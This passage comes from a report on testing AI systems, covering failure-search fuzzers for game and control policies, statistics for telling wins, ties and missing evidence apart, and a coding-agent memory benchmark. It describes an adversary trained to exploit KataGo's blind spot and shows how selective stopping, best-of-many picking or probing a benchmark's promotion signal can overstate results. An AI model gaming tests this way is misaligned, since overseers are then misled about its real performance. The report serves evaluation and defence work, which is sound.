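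The experiment also often left open whether a failure was avoidable. In Space Invaders, only 38% of the single-policy failures from MDPFuzz had a confirmed solution. Because the selecting policies are so strong, Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others can't be solved, but they didn't prove it.

To measure what the grid contributes, they compared it with simply keeping the 2,500 candidates with the highest difficulty scores. These are the numbers of different observations that the evaluating policies encountered per test case:

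| Game | 2,500 hardest candidates | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

The grid gave more variety in three games and slightly less in Breakout, the simplest of the four. It also spread the passes more evenly across policies. In Asterix, the evaluating policies failed 95% of the 2,500 hardest cases, and one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. That policy would have had a large lead over another on those cases, but the lead might reflect one peculiar skill. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies.

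The experiment's main limitation is that it counts a policy as failing only if its run ends within the first ten steps. A submarine that steers into a trap and sinks on the eleventh step passes, and so does one that survives but never rescues a diver. Any policy that lasts ten steps also counts as proof that the case can be solved, even if it then loses. The results therefore concern immediate blunders, and a longer cutoff could change both the failure rates and the set of cases.

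### A challenger trained on the system's own runs

A policy can perform poorly without crashing, as when a robot reaches its goal by a slow or wasteful route. An oracle that checks only for disasters will miss this. Differential testing catches some of these cases by comparing two programs on the same input, but testers rarely have a second policy of similar quality. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes DELTA, a method that creates one from test data. DELTA first runs a fuzzer against the system for two hours to look for crashes and records everything the system does. It then trains a second policy, the challenger, on those records without using the simulator again.

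In the last stage, a second fuzzer runs the system and the challenger from the same starting states. It flags a state if

$$R_{\text{challenger}} > R_{\text{system}}+\delta$$

where $R$ is the total reward and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth reporting. The fuzzer favours states that are new, states where the challenger is ahead, and states where the two policies take different paths.

He et al. tried this on five standard control tasks. They found an average of 2,518 flagged states per task, 50.2% more than the best of three existing fuzzers. All four methods used the same challenger and two-hour limit, so the improvement came from the search.

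| Task | Flagged states | Distinct regions containing them |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,508 |

The totals make the systems look worse than they are. The experiments set $\delta$ to zero, so any advantage counted. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill and loses one point per step, a state could be flagged because the challenger arrived one step sooner. The 3,752 flagged states in that task fell into only 58 regions. The number of regions is a better summary, though it depends on how finely the testers divide the starting states.

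A challenger can be useful without being better overall. In Acrobot, the challenger averaged slightly less reward than the system (−84.2 against −81.3) but did better from thousands of starting states. DELTA doesn't report how many states favoured the system, so the reader can't tell from its figures which of the two policies is better.

When a challenger fails to beat a system, the reason may be that the challenger is weak. He and colleagues say such a failure confirms that the system is close to the best possible, but in their own results the outcome depended on how the challenger was trained. They trained challengers in three ways, and against the same system in MountainCar, the least successful kind found 1,243 flagged states while the most successful found 3,752. A developer who had tried only a weak challenger would have become more confident in the system just because the challenger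 was weak. All three kinds also learned from the system's own behaviour, so they may never have seen the actions that would have exposed its weaknesses.

The flagged states did help to improve the systems. He and colleagues trained each system further on the runs in which the challenger had done better. They then retested it on the failures from the first stage, and also ran a fresh search for new ones:

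| Task | Failures before | Still failing after retraining | Failures in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 |

The first stage did not check whether the original failures were avoidable. If a retrained policy succeeds from the same state, the failure was avoidable. This was true of every failure in CartPole and MountainCar and about three-quarters of those in Hopper.

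However, a benchmark that keeps the same hard cases after developers have trained on them will overstate how much a weakness has shrunk. In Walker2D, the known failures fell by 98%, but a new search still found 42% as many failures as before.

These tasks have no randomness after the start, so one run per policy is enough. He and colleagues also tried a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, where they ran each policy five times from every state and flagged a state only if the difference was statistically significant. DELTA found 88 such states, compared with 32 for the best existing fuzzer. Language-model agents would also need repeated runs.

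### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

High average strength can hide a serious weakness. KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned what made it blunder. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

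Human amateurs can easily beat the adversary, so KataGo's losses were avoidable in the sense used above. The adversary's most successful strategy gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

Playing more games against strong opponents would probably not have exposed this weakness, because strong players have little reason to play the way the adversary did. Comparing several top programs might not have helped either, because the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never practised against. If a panel of such programs had selected the test cases, they might all have failed the same positions, and the difficulty score would have excluded those positions.

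Gross and colleagues describe adversarial testing of a spacecraft in which the tester feeds it false altitude readings. If the readings are false enough, no policy could land safely, so a crash may have been unavoidable. The attack on the Go program KataGo is more convincing evidence of a weakness because the adversary used only legal moves on a board that KataGo could see in full.

KataGo's developers tried to defend against the attack by training the program on positions that contained the ring pattern, which helped against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues in 2024, tested this defence and two others. One was to repeatedly train new adversaries and then train KataGo against them. The other was to replace KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a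 newly trained adversary, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. As with the retrained robots, the defenders had to search again to find out whether they had removed the weakness or only the known examples of it.

### Separate reports for typical and selected cases

Results on cases selected for difficulty don't show how a policy performs in everyday use. The evaluating policies in Betten and colleagues' experiment all played Seaquest well, but they failed 91.7% of the cases that the 15 selecting policies had picked from the genetic search. That figure measures how well the selection worked, and a longer search might have raised it. Someone who took it as a forecast of everyday performance would reject a good policy.

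Ordinary runs can miss a policy's weaknesses because they rarely start in the places where the policy is weak. He and colleagues tested systems on five control tasks, and the systems succeeded in 93% to 99% of 100 ordinary runs per task. A search for failures then found between 77 and 1,184 per task. A policy that fails once in 1,000 ordinary runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

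The remedy is to publish two reports and never average them:

| | Typical cases | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A random sample of the situations that users bring | A search for failures |
| Main result | Pass rate | Number of distinct avoidable failures |
| Details the reader needs | Where the sample came from | The search method, its time limit, and the evidence that the failures were avoidable |
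| Use | Predicting ordinary performance | Finding weaknesses to repair or guard against |

The method of selecting test cases matters even more when a system is compared with a baseline. Suppose each fails in 4% of states, with no overlap. If testers search only for the system's failures and then run both policies on them, the system fails every case while the baseline passes them all, although the two are equally good. Searching only for the baseline's failures would reverse the result. Testers can avoid this false loss by using other policies to select the cases, as Betten and colleagues did, or by searching for each policy's failures for the same length of time and reporting how many they found for each.

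Testers could in principle combine the two reports by weighting each selected case by how often it arises in practice. This works for hazards such as gusts of wind, whose frequency doesn't depend on the policy's weaknesses, but it fails when people can choose the situation. Before 2023, the ring attack would have had a weight close to zero in any sample of ordinary Go games, but anyone who has read about it can now play it in every game.

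## How can a loss, a tie and a lack of evidence be told apart?

Whichever test cases designers choose, luck affects how many a system passes. It can make one of two equally good systems look better, or make unequal systems look tied. Many researchers don't check for this. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers on text generation and found that the share with no statistical test or interval rose from 57.3% in 2022 to 61.5% in 2024.

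### One comparison on 60 tasks

Suppose a system and its baseline each attempt the same 60 pass-or-fail tasks once:

| | Baseline passes | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| System passes | 28 | 12 |
| System fails | 8 | 12 |

The system passes 40 of the 60 tasks and the baseline passes 36, a lead of 6.7 percentage points. Both get the same result on 40 tasks, so those tasks don't show which is better. The evidence comes from the other 20, of which the system alone passes 12 and the baseline alone passes 8.

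If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time, so this result is unremarkable. The calculation is called a sign test or, for pass-or-fail results, an exact McNemar test. Write $n_+$ for the number of tasks that only the system passes and $n_-$ for the number that only the baseline passes. When $n_+$ is the larger,

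$$p = 2\sum_{k=n_+}^{n_++n_-}\binom{n_++n_-}{k}\,2^{-(n_++n_-)}$$

which is 0.50 here. By convention, researchers call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05. With 20 disagreements, that takes a split of at least 15 to 5.

The $p$-value doesn't show how large the system's true lead might be. For that, researchers use a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true lead in about 95% of repeated studies. Over $N$ tasks, the observed lead and its standard error are

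$$D=\frac{n_+-n_-}{N},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{n_++n_--\frac{(n_+-n_-)^2}{N}}$$

and the interval is $D \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. In the example it is 6.7 ± 14.5, or −7.8 to +21.2 points. The system might be well ahead of the baseline or clearly behind it.

This comparison is paired, because both sides face the same tasks and the calculation uses the result on each one. A reader who knew only the totals, 40 and 36, would have to treat them as separate samples, which gives a wider interval, from −10.5 to +23.9. Pairing removes the variation from drawing easy or hard tasks, and it helps most when the two sides agree on most tasks. Readers can't use pairing when a benchmark publishes only total scores.

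### Running each task several times

Now suppose the testers run every task five times, which gives them 300 pairs of results in the same proportions. If they treat these as 300 separate tasks, the interval shrinks to between +0.2 and +13.2, and they announce a win.

That interval is too narrow because it treats five runs of one task as five separate tasks. If the system can always cancel a booking and the baseline never can, repeating the cancellation task gives the same result five times. The standard remedy, called clustering, is to average the runs of each task first. This leaves 60 differences, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{60}$.

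Testers can also estimate how much the extra runs are worth. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences in two runs of the same task, then $k$ runs of $N$ tasks carry about as much information as

$$\frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 pairs count as 100, and the interval is −4.6 to +17.9. With $\rho = 1$ they count as 60, and the extra runs add nothing.

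In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained language models to defend correct answers against bad objections and to give up wrong answers when the objection is right. Their main test pairs each of 327 questions with 17 challengers, for 5,559 exchanges per model. Because many exchanges share the same question, they clustered their intervals by question when they broke down the gains on this test.

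On nine other benchmarks, their method raised accuracy after a challenge by an average of 5.9 points, and they give two intervals for that gain. The interval from +4.6 to +7.2 reflects variation between benchmarks, so it helps indicate whether the gain would appear on similar ones. The interval from +5.0 to +6.8 reflects variation between training runs, of which there were only three.

### Why a tie needs a margin

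The interval for the 60-task result includes both a loss of seven points and a gain of 20, so the result doesn't show that the system and its baseline are equal. Many reports would describe it as "no significant difference", and many readers would take that to mean the two are equal. To call them "about equal", testers have to rule out every difference larger than a margin $M$ fixed in advance.

If $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval, the rules are:

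| Finding | Rule | Example with a 10-point margin | Example with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $L>0$ | No | No |
| Worse | $U<0$ | No | No |
| Non-inferior (less than $M$ worse) | $L>-M$ | Yes | No |
| About equal | $L>-M$ and $U<M$ | No | No |

With a 10-point margin, the system is non-inferior, which may be enough to justify switching if it is much cheaper. It can't be called "about equal", because it could still be 20 points better. With a 5-point margin, none of the findings holds and the comparison is undecided.

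*PEAR* (2026), which describes automated research on industrial search engines, uses a simpler rule. A candidate moves to the next stage if the evidence shows a significant gain and drops out if it shows a significant loss. Otherwise it stays for more testing. This rule separates a lack of evidence from a loss, but it cannot identify a tie because it has no margin. A candidate exactly as good as its baseline would usually stay in testing until someone decided to stop.

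Even the highest possible $p$-value doesn't establish a tie. In the preprint *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, about software that improves robot policies without supervision, Yu (2026) retested two saved versions of a policy that had earlier scored 48% and 53%. In 200 new paired attempts, each version succeeded 46% of the time, including 33 attempts where the other failed, so $p$ is 1. But the confidence interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points. Yu correctly concludes only that the test detected no difference.

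The opposite mistake is to treat every significant result as important. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, illustrates this with a study of a reading app in which $p$ = 0.034. In a larger study, the same $p$-value would correspond to a smaller gain, and in a large enough study the gain would be negligible. On 10,000 tasks with the same rate of disagreement as in the example, a lead of 1.2 points would be significant. Its interval would also lie well inside a 5-point margin, so the system would be both better than the baseline and about equal to it, with a real advantage that is too small to matter.

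### How many tasks would settle it?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the system's true lead is 6.7 points, a 60-task test has about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it. A non-significant $p$-value was therefore likely even if the system is better.

The number of tasks required depends on what the testers want to rule out. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the true lead and the value they want to exclude, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the difference on one task. For an 80% chance of success with a 95% interval, they need about

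$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

tasks. In the example the two sides disagree on a third of the tasks, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.33. These are the results:

| What the testers want to show | True lead | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | 6.7 points | 580 |
| Less than 5 points worse | 6.7 points | 190 |
| Less than 5 points worse | 0 | 1,050 |
| Within 5 points either way | 0 | 1,400 |

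The last row needs a slightly larger multiplier than the formula gives, because both ends of the interval have to fall inside the margin.

A tie takes the most tasks to establish, so a small benchmark will label most failures to beat the baseline "undecided". Designers can use fewer tasks if the system and baseline rarely disagree. If the two disagree on 10% of tasks instead of 33%, about 170 tasks would be enough to detect the 6.7-point lead.

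The 6.7 points are an uncertain estimate, so it is safer to plan the test around the smallest lead worth having. If that lead is three points, the test needs about 2,900 tasks.

### Nine successes in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that shows how low statistical power affects a conclusion. The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants could use leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

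The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%; $p$ = 0.759). Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

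Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited the trial's power. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a different quantity from the main outcome, although the two intervals have the same upper end. Under this statistical model, the probability that language models help at all is 85.5%.

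They conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. The observed rates are consistent with that, but the intervals don't exclude a doubling, which many people would call substantial. A trial meant to show that a model is safe to release should have to rule out a dangerous increase. The main result passes this test if the highest acceptable success rate is three times the control group's, but not if it is twice. Without such a limit, a developer who wanted to find "no significant difference" could make that result more likely by running a small trial.

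### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester with $p$ = 0.50 after 60 tasks may add tasks in batches and stop once the result is significant. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Yu simulated this with two robot policies that both succeed 56.5% of the time. The software compared them after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200, and promoted the new policy at the first significant result. It falsely promoted the new policy in 16.1% of the simulated runs, about three times the nominal 5%.

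Checking more often produces more false claims of a difference. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents in games with hidden information, simulated a contest in which neither side had an advantage. The simulated tester checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th on, and stopped when the interval excluded zero. The tester wrongly claimed a difference in 61.35% of 2,000 runs, and half of those claims came by the 59th hand.

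The simplest protection is to fix the number of tasks and test once. If testers need to check results along the way, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends fixing the number of checks in advance and dividing the permitted error rate among them. With 12 checks and a total of 5%, a result at any one check would need a $p$-value below about 0.004 to count as significant.

Another approach allows a check after every task. Imagine betting on each disagreement, starting with $1. The money is multiplied by 1.3 when the system wins and by 0.7 when the baseline wins. If the two are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

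$$P\left(\text{the money ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the tester may stop and declare the system better whenever the money reaches $20. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. After the 60 tasks in the example, it stands at

$$1.3^{12}\times 0.7^{8}=1.34$$

which is nowhere near 20. If the system went on winning 60% of the disagreements, it would take roughly 200 of them, or 600 tasks, to get there.

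The tester has to choose the multipliers before seeing the results they apply to. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 runs with no real effect and up to 500 observations each. The total reached 20, a false positive, in 4.2% of runs when the multipliers were fixed in advance and in 22.5% when they were fitted to the same data they scored.

Yu's simulation compares several rules on the same robot task. The third column is the chance of detecting a true gain of eight points:

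| Rule | False promotions | Power | Average attempts before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test after every 100 attempts | 0.161 | – | – |
| One check at 100 attempts, requiring a 12-point gain | 0.049 | 0.31 | 100 |
| E-process | 0.003 | 0.61 | 920 |
| Mixture sequential test, a related method | 0.007 | 0.86 | 700 |

The low error rates in the last two rows depend on pairing. Yu also simulated evaluations in which each policy had its own random disturbance, as might happen if the server performed well on the day the system was tested and badly on the day the baseline was. The false promotion rate then rose to between 0.118 and 0.505, even with the e-process, because a stopping rule can't correct for a difference in test conditions.

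### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing 20 cells, or 20 rival baselines, creates the same problem as checking 20 times. The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons $m$:

$$p_i<\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

With 20 comparisons and $\alpha = 0.05$, each $p$-value has to be below 0.0025. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%.

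In the laboratory trial, the result most favourable to language models was on cell culture. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without ($p$ = 0.025). But this was one of four individual tasks tested, and multiplying $p$ by four to correct for that gives 0.10. The result is a good reason to test cell culture again, but it is weak evidence on its own.

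The correction's stricter threshold produces fewer false losses but also misses more real ones. With it, detecting the 6.7-point lead in the running example would take about 1,100 tasks for each of the 20 comparisons, up from 580. Holm's method recovers some of the lost power with the same guarantee. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With three $p$-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are significant under Holm.

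Choosing the best of many versions is an easily overlooked form of multiple comparison. Yu's software tried 27 rounds of changes to one robot policy, measured each on 100 attempts, and recorded a best score of 63%. The same policy averaged 56.5% over 1,200 attempts. In the simulation, the highest of 27 such scores was on average 9.8 points too high, more than the improvement the software was meant to find. Only new attempts can give a fair estimate of the winning version's score.

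Hiding the scores doesn't completely solve this. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer who learns only whether the benchmark promoted each version. From those yes-or-no answers, the developer works out which changes happen to score well on the particular test tasks, and combines them into a version that has no real advantage but may still be promoted.

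Developers who test many candidates and want to stop early need to correct for both. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026), a paper on automated research into trading rules, gives each candidate a share of the total error rate. With 20 candidates and equal shares, the threshold for each e-process rises from 20 to 400.

### Rules written before the results

Evaluators also have to set the margin before they see the results. In the 60-task example, someone who had already seen the lower limit of −7.8 could pick a margin of eight points and declare the system non-inferior. A defensible margin is based on what the system saves and what its extra failures cost. If the system saves $1 per task and each extra failure costs $20, five extra failures per 100 tasks would cancel the saving, so the margin should be no more than five points.

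Researchers can also commit to other criteria in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, and for the airline agent experiments, Yadav set how large a drop would count as detecting a defect. Abbasloo and Cheng registered a prediction that their method would do almost nothing for Qwen3 14B, because that model already gave up very few correct answers. Its accuracy after a challenge rose from 71.1% to 73.4%, while Gemma 3 12B's rose 15 points. But none of these commitments is a non-inferiority margin, so none can establish that a non-significant result is a tie.

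Yu's first rule promoted any policy that gained eight points, including one whose gain had a $p$-value of about 0.25. After that, Yu raised the threshold for promotion without further tests to 12 points. In a comparison based on measurements of eight saved versions of another policy, the new rule made 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with 0.005 for the old one. But a rule that rarely promotes a worse policy can also miss a much better one. The versions the new rule selected succeeded only 50.0% of the time on held-out tasks, compared with 51.8% under the old rule and 60.0% for taking the last version.

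### Testing for dominance over several measures

A claim of dominance covers several measures, such as accuracy and speed. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) describes two simple ways to test such a claim. One of them, the all-test, requires the system to be significantly better on every measure. This test rarely confirms a false claim, but it often misses true ones. With three independent measures and 80% power on each, a system that is better on all of them passes only 51% of the time.

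Under the one-test, the system must be significantly better on at least one measure and not significantly worse on any other. This wrongly treats a lack of evidence for a loss as evidence that there was none, and Jansen and colleagues show that the test's error rate exceeds the nominal 5%. The test can be fixed by requiring non-inferiority on every measure, each with its own margin, and superiority on at least one. If the system in the 60-task example were also significantly cheaper, it would pass with a 10-point margin on accuracy and fail with a 5-point one. The non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because the system has to pass all of them, but the superiority tests do because it has to pass only one.

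Jansen and colleagues' own method avoids choosing weights for the measures. Users may value accuracy and speed differently, but all of them prefer more of each. Write $u$ for a utility function, which gives the value that one such user places on any combination of scores, and $X_S$ and $X_B$ for the scores of the system and the baseline on a randomly drawn task. The system dominates if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X_S)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(X_B)]\quad\text{for every admissible } u$$

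so that no reasonable user would expect to do better with the baseline. The method accepts ratings that have an order but no numerical scale, such as poor, fair and good. Suppose the system's answers are good on 50% of tasks, fair on 40% and poor on 10%, and the baseline's are good on 40%, fair on 40% and poor on 20%. Everyone should then prefer the system. If the system's answers were instead 60% good and 30% poor, someone who mainly wants to avoid poor answers would prefer the baseline, and neither would dominate.

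To test this on a sample of tasks, a program finds the utility function least favourable to the system and records the system's advantage under it. It then shuffles the pooled results between system and baseline many times, recalculating that figure each time. If the real figure is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the result is significant. In simulations with seven classifiers, this test recovered their true order at least as well as the all-test in every setting.

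The method leaves many pairs incomparable, as Jansen and colleagues intend, so a buyer still has to decide which measure matters more. A significant result rejects only the hypothesis that the system and baseline are equally good or that the baseline dominates. To confirm dominance by the system, the test would have to reject the hypothesis that the system doesn't dominate, and Jansen and colleagues found that version too difficult to analyse.

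Like a performance profile, this kind of dominance doesn't show results on individual tasks, because it depends only on how often each combination of scores occurs. With a single measure on a full numerical scale, the method reduces to comparing averages, so it can hide a loss in one cell.

The later paper *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* uses an easier test, which is whether a method belongs to the front, the set of methods that no other method strictly dominates. A method with the best average on one numerical measure belongs to the front even if it is the worst on all the others, so a system can be on the front and still lose to its baseline on most of the measures a user cares about.

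Garces Arias and colleagues applied this test to 50 passages, each continued once by a person and once by each of five automatic methods running on a small language model. They used an automatic quality score and ratings by two of the researchers, who didn't know the source of each text. Human writing belonged to the front, meaning none of the automatic methods dominated it. They also found that this result stays significant if one passage is unrepresentative, but they could not guarantee that if two are.

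## What happened when a benchmark's authors let their own system lose?

Fixing rules in advance matters most when the people who write them also built the system under test. In August 2026, a single independent researcher published DreamBench-SWE, a benchmark for the memory of coding agents. The researcher had specified beforehand, in the benchmark's rules, that it could be valid even if the researcher's own memory system lost. That system failed to show an advantage over a much simpler baseline, and the researcher reported this as the main result.

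### Facts that an agent cannot guess

DreamBench-SWE has 60 tasks, each with three working sessions on the same small software project. In the first two sessions, the agent comes across a fact, such as a reviewer's rule about the format of an error message. In the third, it gets a job that depends on that fact, and only this session is scored. In one task, the agent has to write a function that returns the project's schema identifier, an arbitrary string that appeared only in an earlier session.

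A pass would be poor evidence of memory if the agent could guess the fact. For the new tasks, a language model therefore wrote a draft with blanks in place of the key strings, and a program filled the blanks with random characters that no model could have learned in training. The same string appeared in the earlier session, the reference solution and the oracle.

The agent works in a container that holds neither the oracle, which runs the finished code, nor the reference solution. An audit of the first trial found that agents could read both, so the author discarded that trial's results and added the container. The container still has an internet connection because the model runs on outside servers, so it protects only the files.

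### Admission tests for each task

Thirty of the 60 tasks came from earlier versions of the benchmark. The other 30 were new, and each had to meet these conditions:

- An agent with no memory fails the third session.
- The reference solution passes.
- The random strings come from the program, and not from a person or a model.
- Neither the prompt nor the project's files reveal the answer.
- If the task is meant to test more than exact recall, no single earlier event contains the answer.

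The first two conditions are the null-agent and reference-solution checks described earlier. The null agent here is the no-memory agent, which can write code but lacks the one ability the benchmark measures.

No more than four tasks could share a template, and task designers were not allowed to aim at making the strongest baseline fail. Once any agent with memory had attempted the third session of a new task, nobody could write another task. All 30 new tasks passed the admission tests.

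### The system and its strongest baseline

The author's system runs mostly between sessions. A language model reads the session record and writes short labelled notes, such as a project rule or a lesson from a failure. Other components look for contradictions between notes and mark outdated ones. The full version also keeps the exact text of the event that contained the fact.

The strongest baseline keeps only that text, one entry per session, with no notes or maintenance. Every agent ran on GPT-5.5 with the same tools and the same limit on how much memory text it could read.

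The allowance did not cover the maintenance work between sessions. In a follow-up test, the full system used 174 million tokens, about 79 times as many as the baseline's 2.2 million. The recorded costs are nearly equal, at $11.76 for the full system and $10.90 for the baseline, so they probably leave out most of the maintenance. At the baseline's cost per token, 174 million tokens would cost about $860. Under the rule for unequal budgets, the result would be undecided even if the full system led by more than chance could explain.

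### What a loss was allowed to mean

The author froze the rules on 4 July 2026, before writing the new tasks and two days before the main test. The rules set one main comparison, between the full system and the word-for-word baseline. If the difference wasn't significant, the author had to say that the test had not established an advantage, even if other analyses or a favourable subset of tasks showed one.

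A loss by the author's system would not count against the benchmark as long as the tasks could distinguish between different kinds of memory. But the author had to abandon the test or call it exploratory if the no-memory agent passed more than half of its runs, if an oracle leaked, or if anyone changed a task after seeing results. These rules separate whether the benchmark works from whether the author's system is good, two questions that authors often merge.

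The rules also set thresholds for narrower claims, and the system missed several. At least 45% of the memories it retrieved had to be useful, but only 26.4% were, compared with 55.6% for the baseline. A stricter version, which retrieved fewer memories, had to pass 60% of its runs but passed only 43%. The author therefore dropped the general claim that the system manages memory better.

### The main result

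Each agent attempted every task three times, for 180 runs:

| Memory | Runs passed, of 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Summary of each session | 21 |
| Written reflections on each session | 67 |
| Word-for-word baseline | 89 |
| Full system | 95 |
| Full system without the notes | 84 |
| Full system without the exact text | 80 |
| The same, also without contradiction repair | 88 |

The full system's lead over the baseline is six runs, or 3.3 percentage points. The significance test treats the three runs of a task as one unit. For task $t$, let $d_t$ be the number of runs that only the full system passed minus the number that only the baseline passed. The total is

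$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{60} d_t = 21-15 = 6$$

If the two were equally good, swapping their results on any task would make no systematic difference. The test therefore recomputes the total for every combination of signs of the $d_t$. The total is at least 6 or at most −6 in 51.8% of these combinations, so $p$ = 0.518.

A rough 95% interval for the lead, worked back from that $p$-value, runs from −5 to +12 points. With no margin fixed in advance, the comparison is undecided, and the author says it doesn't establish a tie. The test also had little power. The two sides differed on only 36 of the 180 runs, so at most 36 tasks could favour either one. The author calculates that if 30 tasks favoured one side or the other, and the full system had a 65% chance of winning each, the test would detect its advantage only 36% of the time.

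Removing contradiction repair from the version without the exact text raised its count from 80 to 88. Removing any one of three other components lowered it to between 72 and 79. The author didn't test the eight-run difference for significance, and it may be luck. But the result doesn't support the idea that repairing contradictions helps, and the question would not have come up if the author had reported only on the complete system.

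An earlier finding in the system's favour did not hold up either. In the first version of the benchmark, which had 22 tasks, the notes beat written reflections by a statistically significant margin ($p$ = 0.037 after correction). On the 60 tasks, the notes led by 80 to 67, but the difference was not statistically significant even before correction ($p$ = 0.279).

Simple storage has done well elsewhere too. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems with an agent that kept its own plain text files. The agent ranked best across five kinds of task.

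### Six tasks that decide who leads

The author sorted the tasks into ten families by what they demand of a memory:

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Baseline | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one exact fact | 18 | 48 of 54 | 46 of 54 |
| Pick the right fact among similar ones | 6 | 15 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Use a new fact that replaced an old one | 7 | 13 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Carry a changed rule over to another place | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
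| Apply a preference only where it belongs | 6 | 4 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Decide between conflicting sources | 5 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Combine facts from several events | 7 | 6 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Edit a source file, not the copy generated from it | 4 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Ignore a lesson that later proved false | 4 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Ignore memories that have no bearing on the job | 2 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

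The baseline and the full system each lead in four families. Most of the families are too small to support a conclusion on their own, and the author treats all these figures as descriptive.

The last two families failed the author's own standard because the no-memory agent passed all 18 of their runs, so no memory system could improve on it there. The author ruled out both families as evidence that a system can ignore bad memories. Yet all six tasks had passed an admission test that required the no-memory agent to fail. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Bad luck at admission is an unlikely cause, since the agent passed all 18 runs again in the follow-up.

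An agent with no memory has no false lesson to act on, so it should do well on such tasks if it can write the code. Adding memory can't improve on that result but can make it much worse, which makes the tasks suitable for detecting harm. *agent-memory-bench*, another benchmark for coding agents, defines damage as a memory system failing a task that the agent solved without it. By that standard, the word-for-word baseline did damage in all 18 runs, the version that keeps only notes did none, and the full system, which keeps both notes and exact text, did damage in nine. DreamBench-SWE's own measure of harmful memories missed this pattern because it was zero for every system. Six tasks are too few to support a finding about memory, but the pattern is a reason to write more of them.

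The full system leads only because of the same six tasks, which its author considers invalid for their intended purpose. Without them, the baseline passes 89 of 162 runs and the full system passes 86. The rules forbid removing tasks after the results are in, so the official score remains 95 for the system and 89 for the baseline.

### The follow-up with outside products

Later in July the author reran the same 60 tasks to include commercial memory products, under new rules frozen before the run. One of these products, Mem0, normally uses a language model to extract facts from a session, but it can also store the text unchanged.

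| Memory | Main test, of 180 | Follow-up, of 180 | Follow-up without the six tasks, of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 3 |
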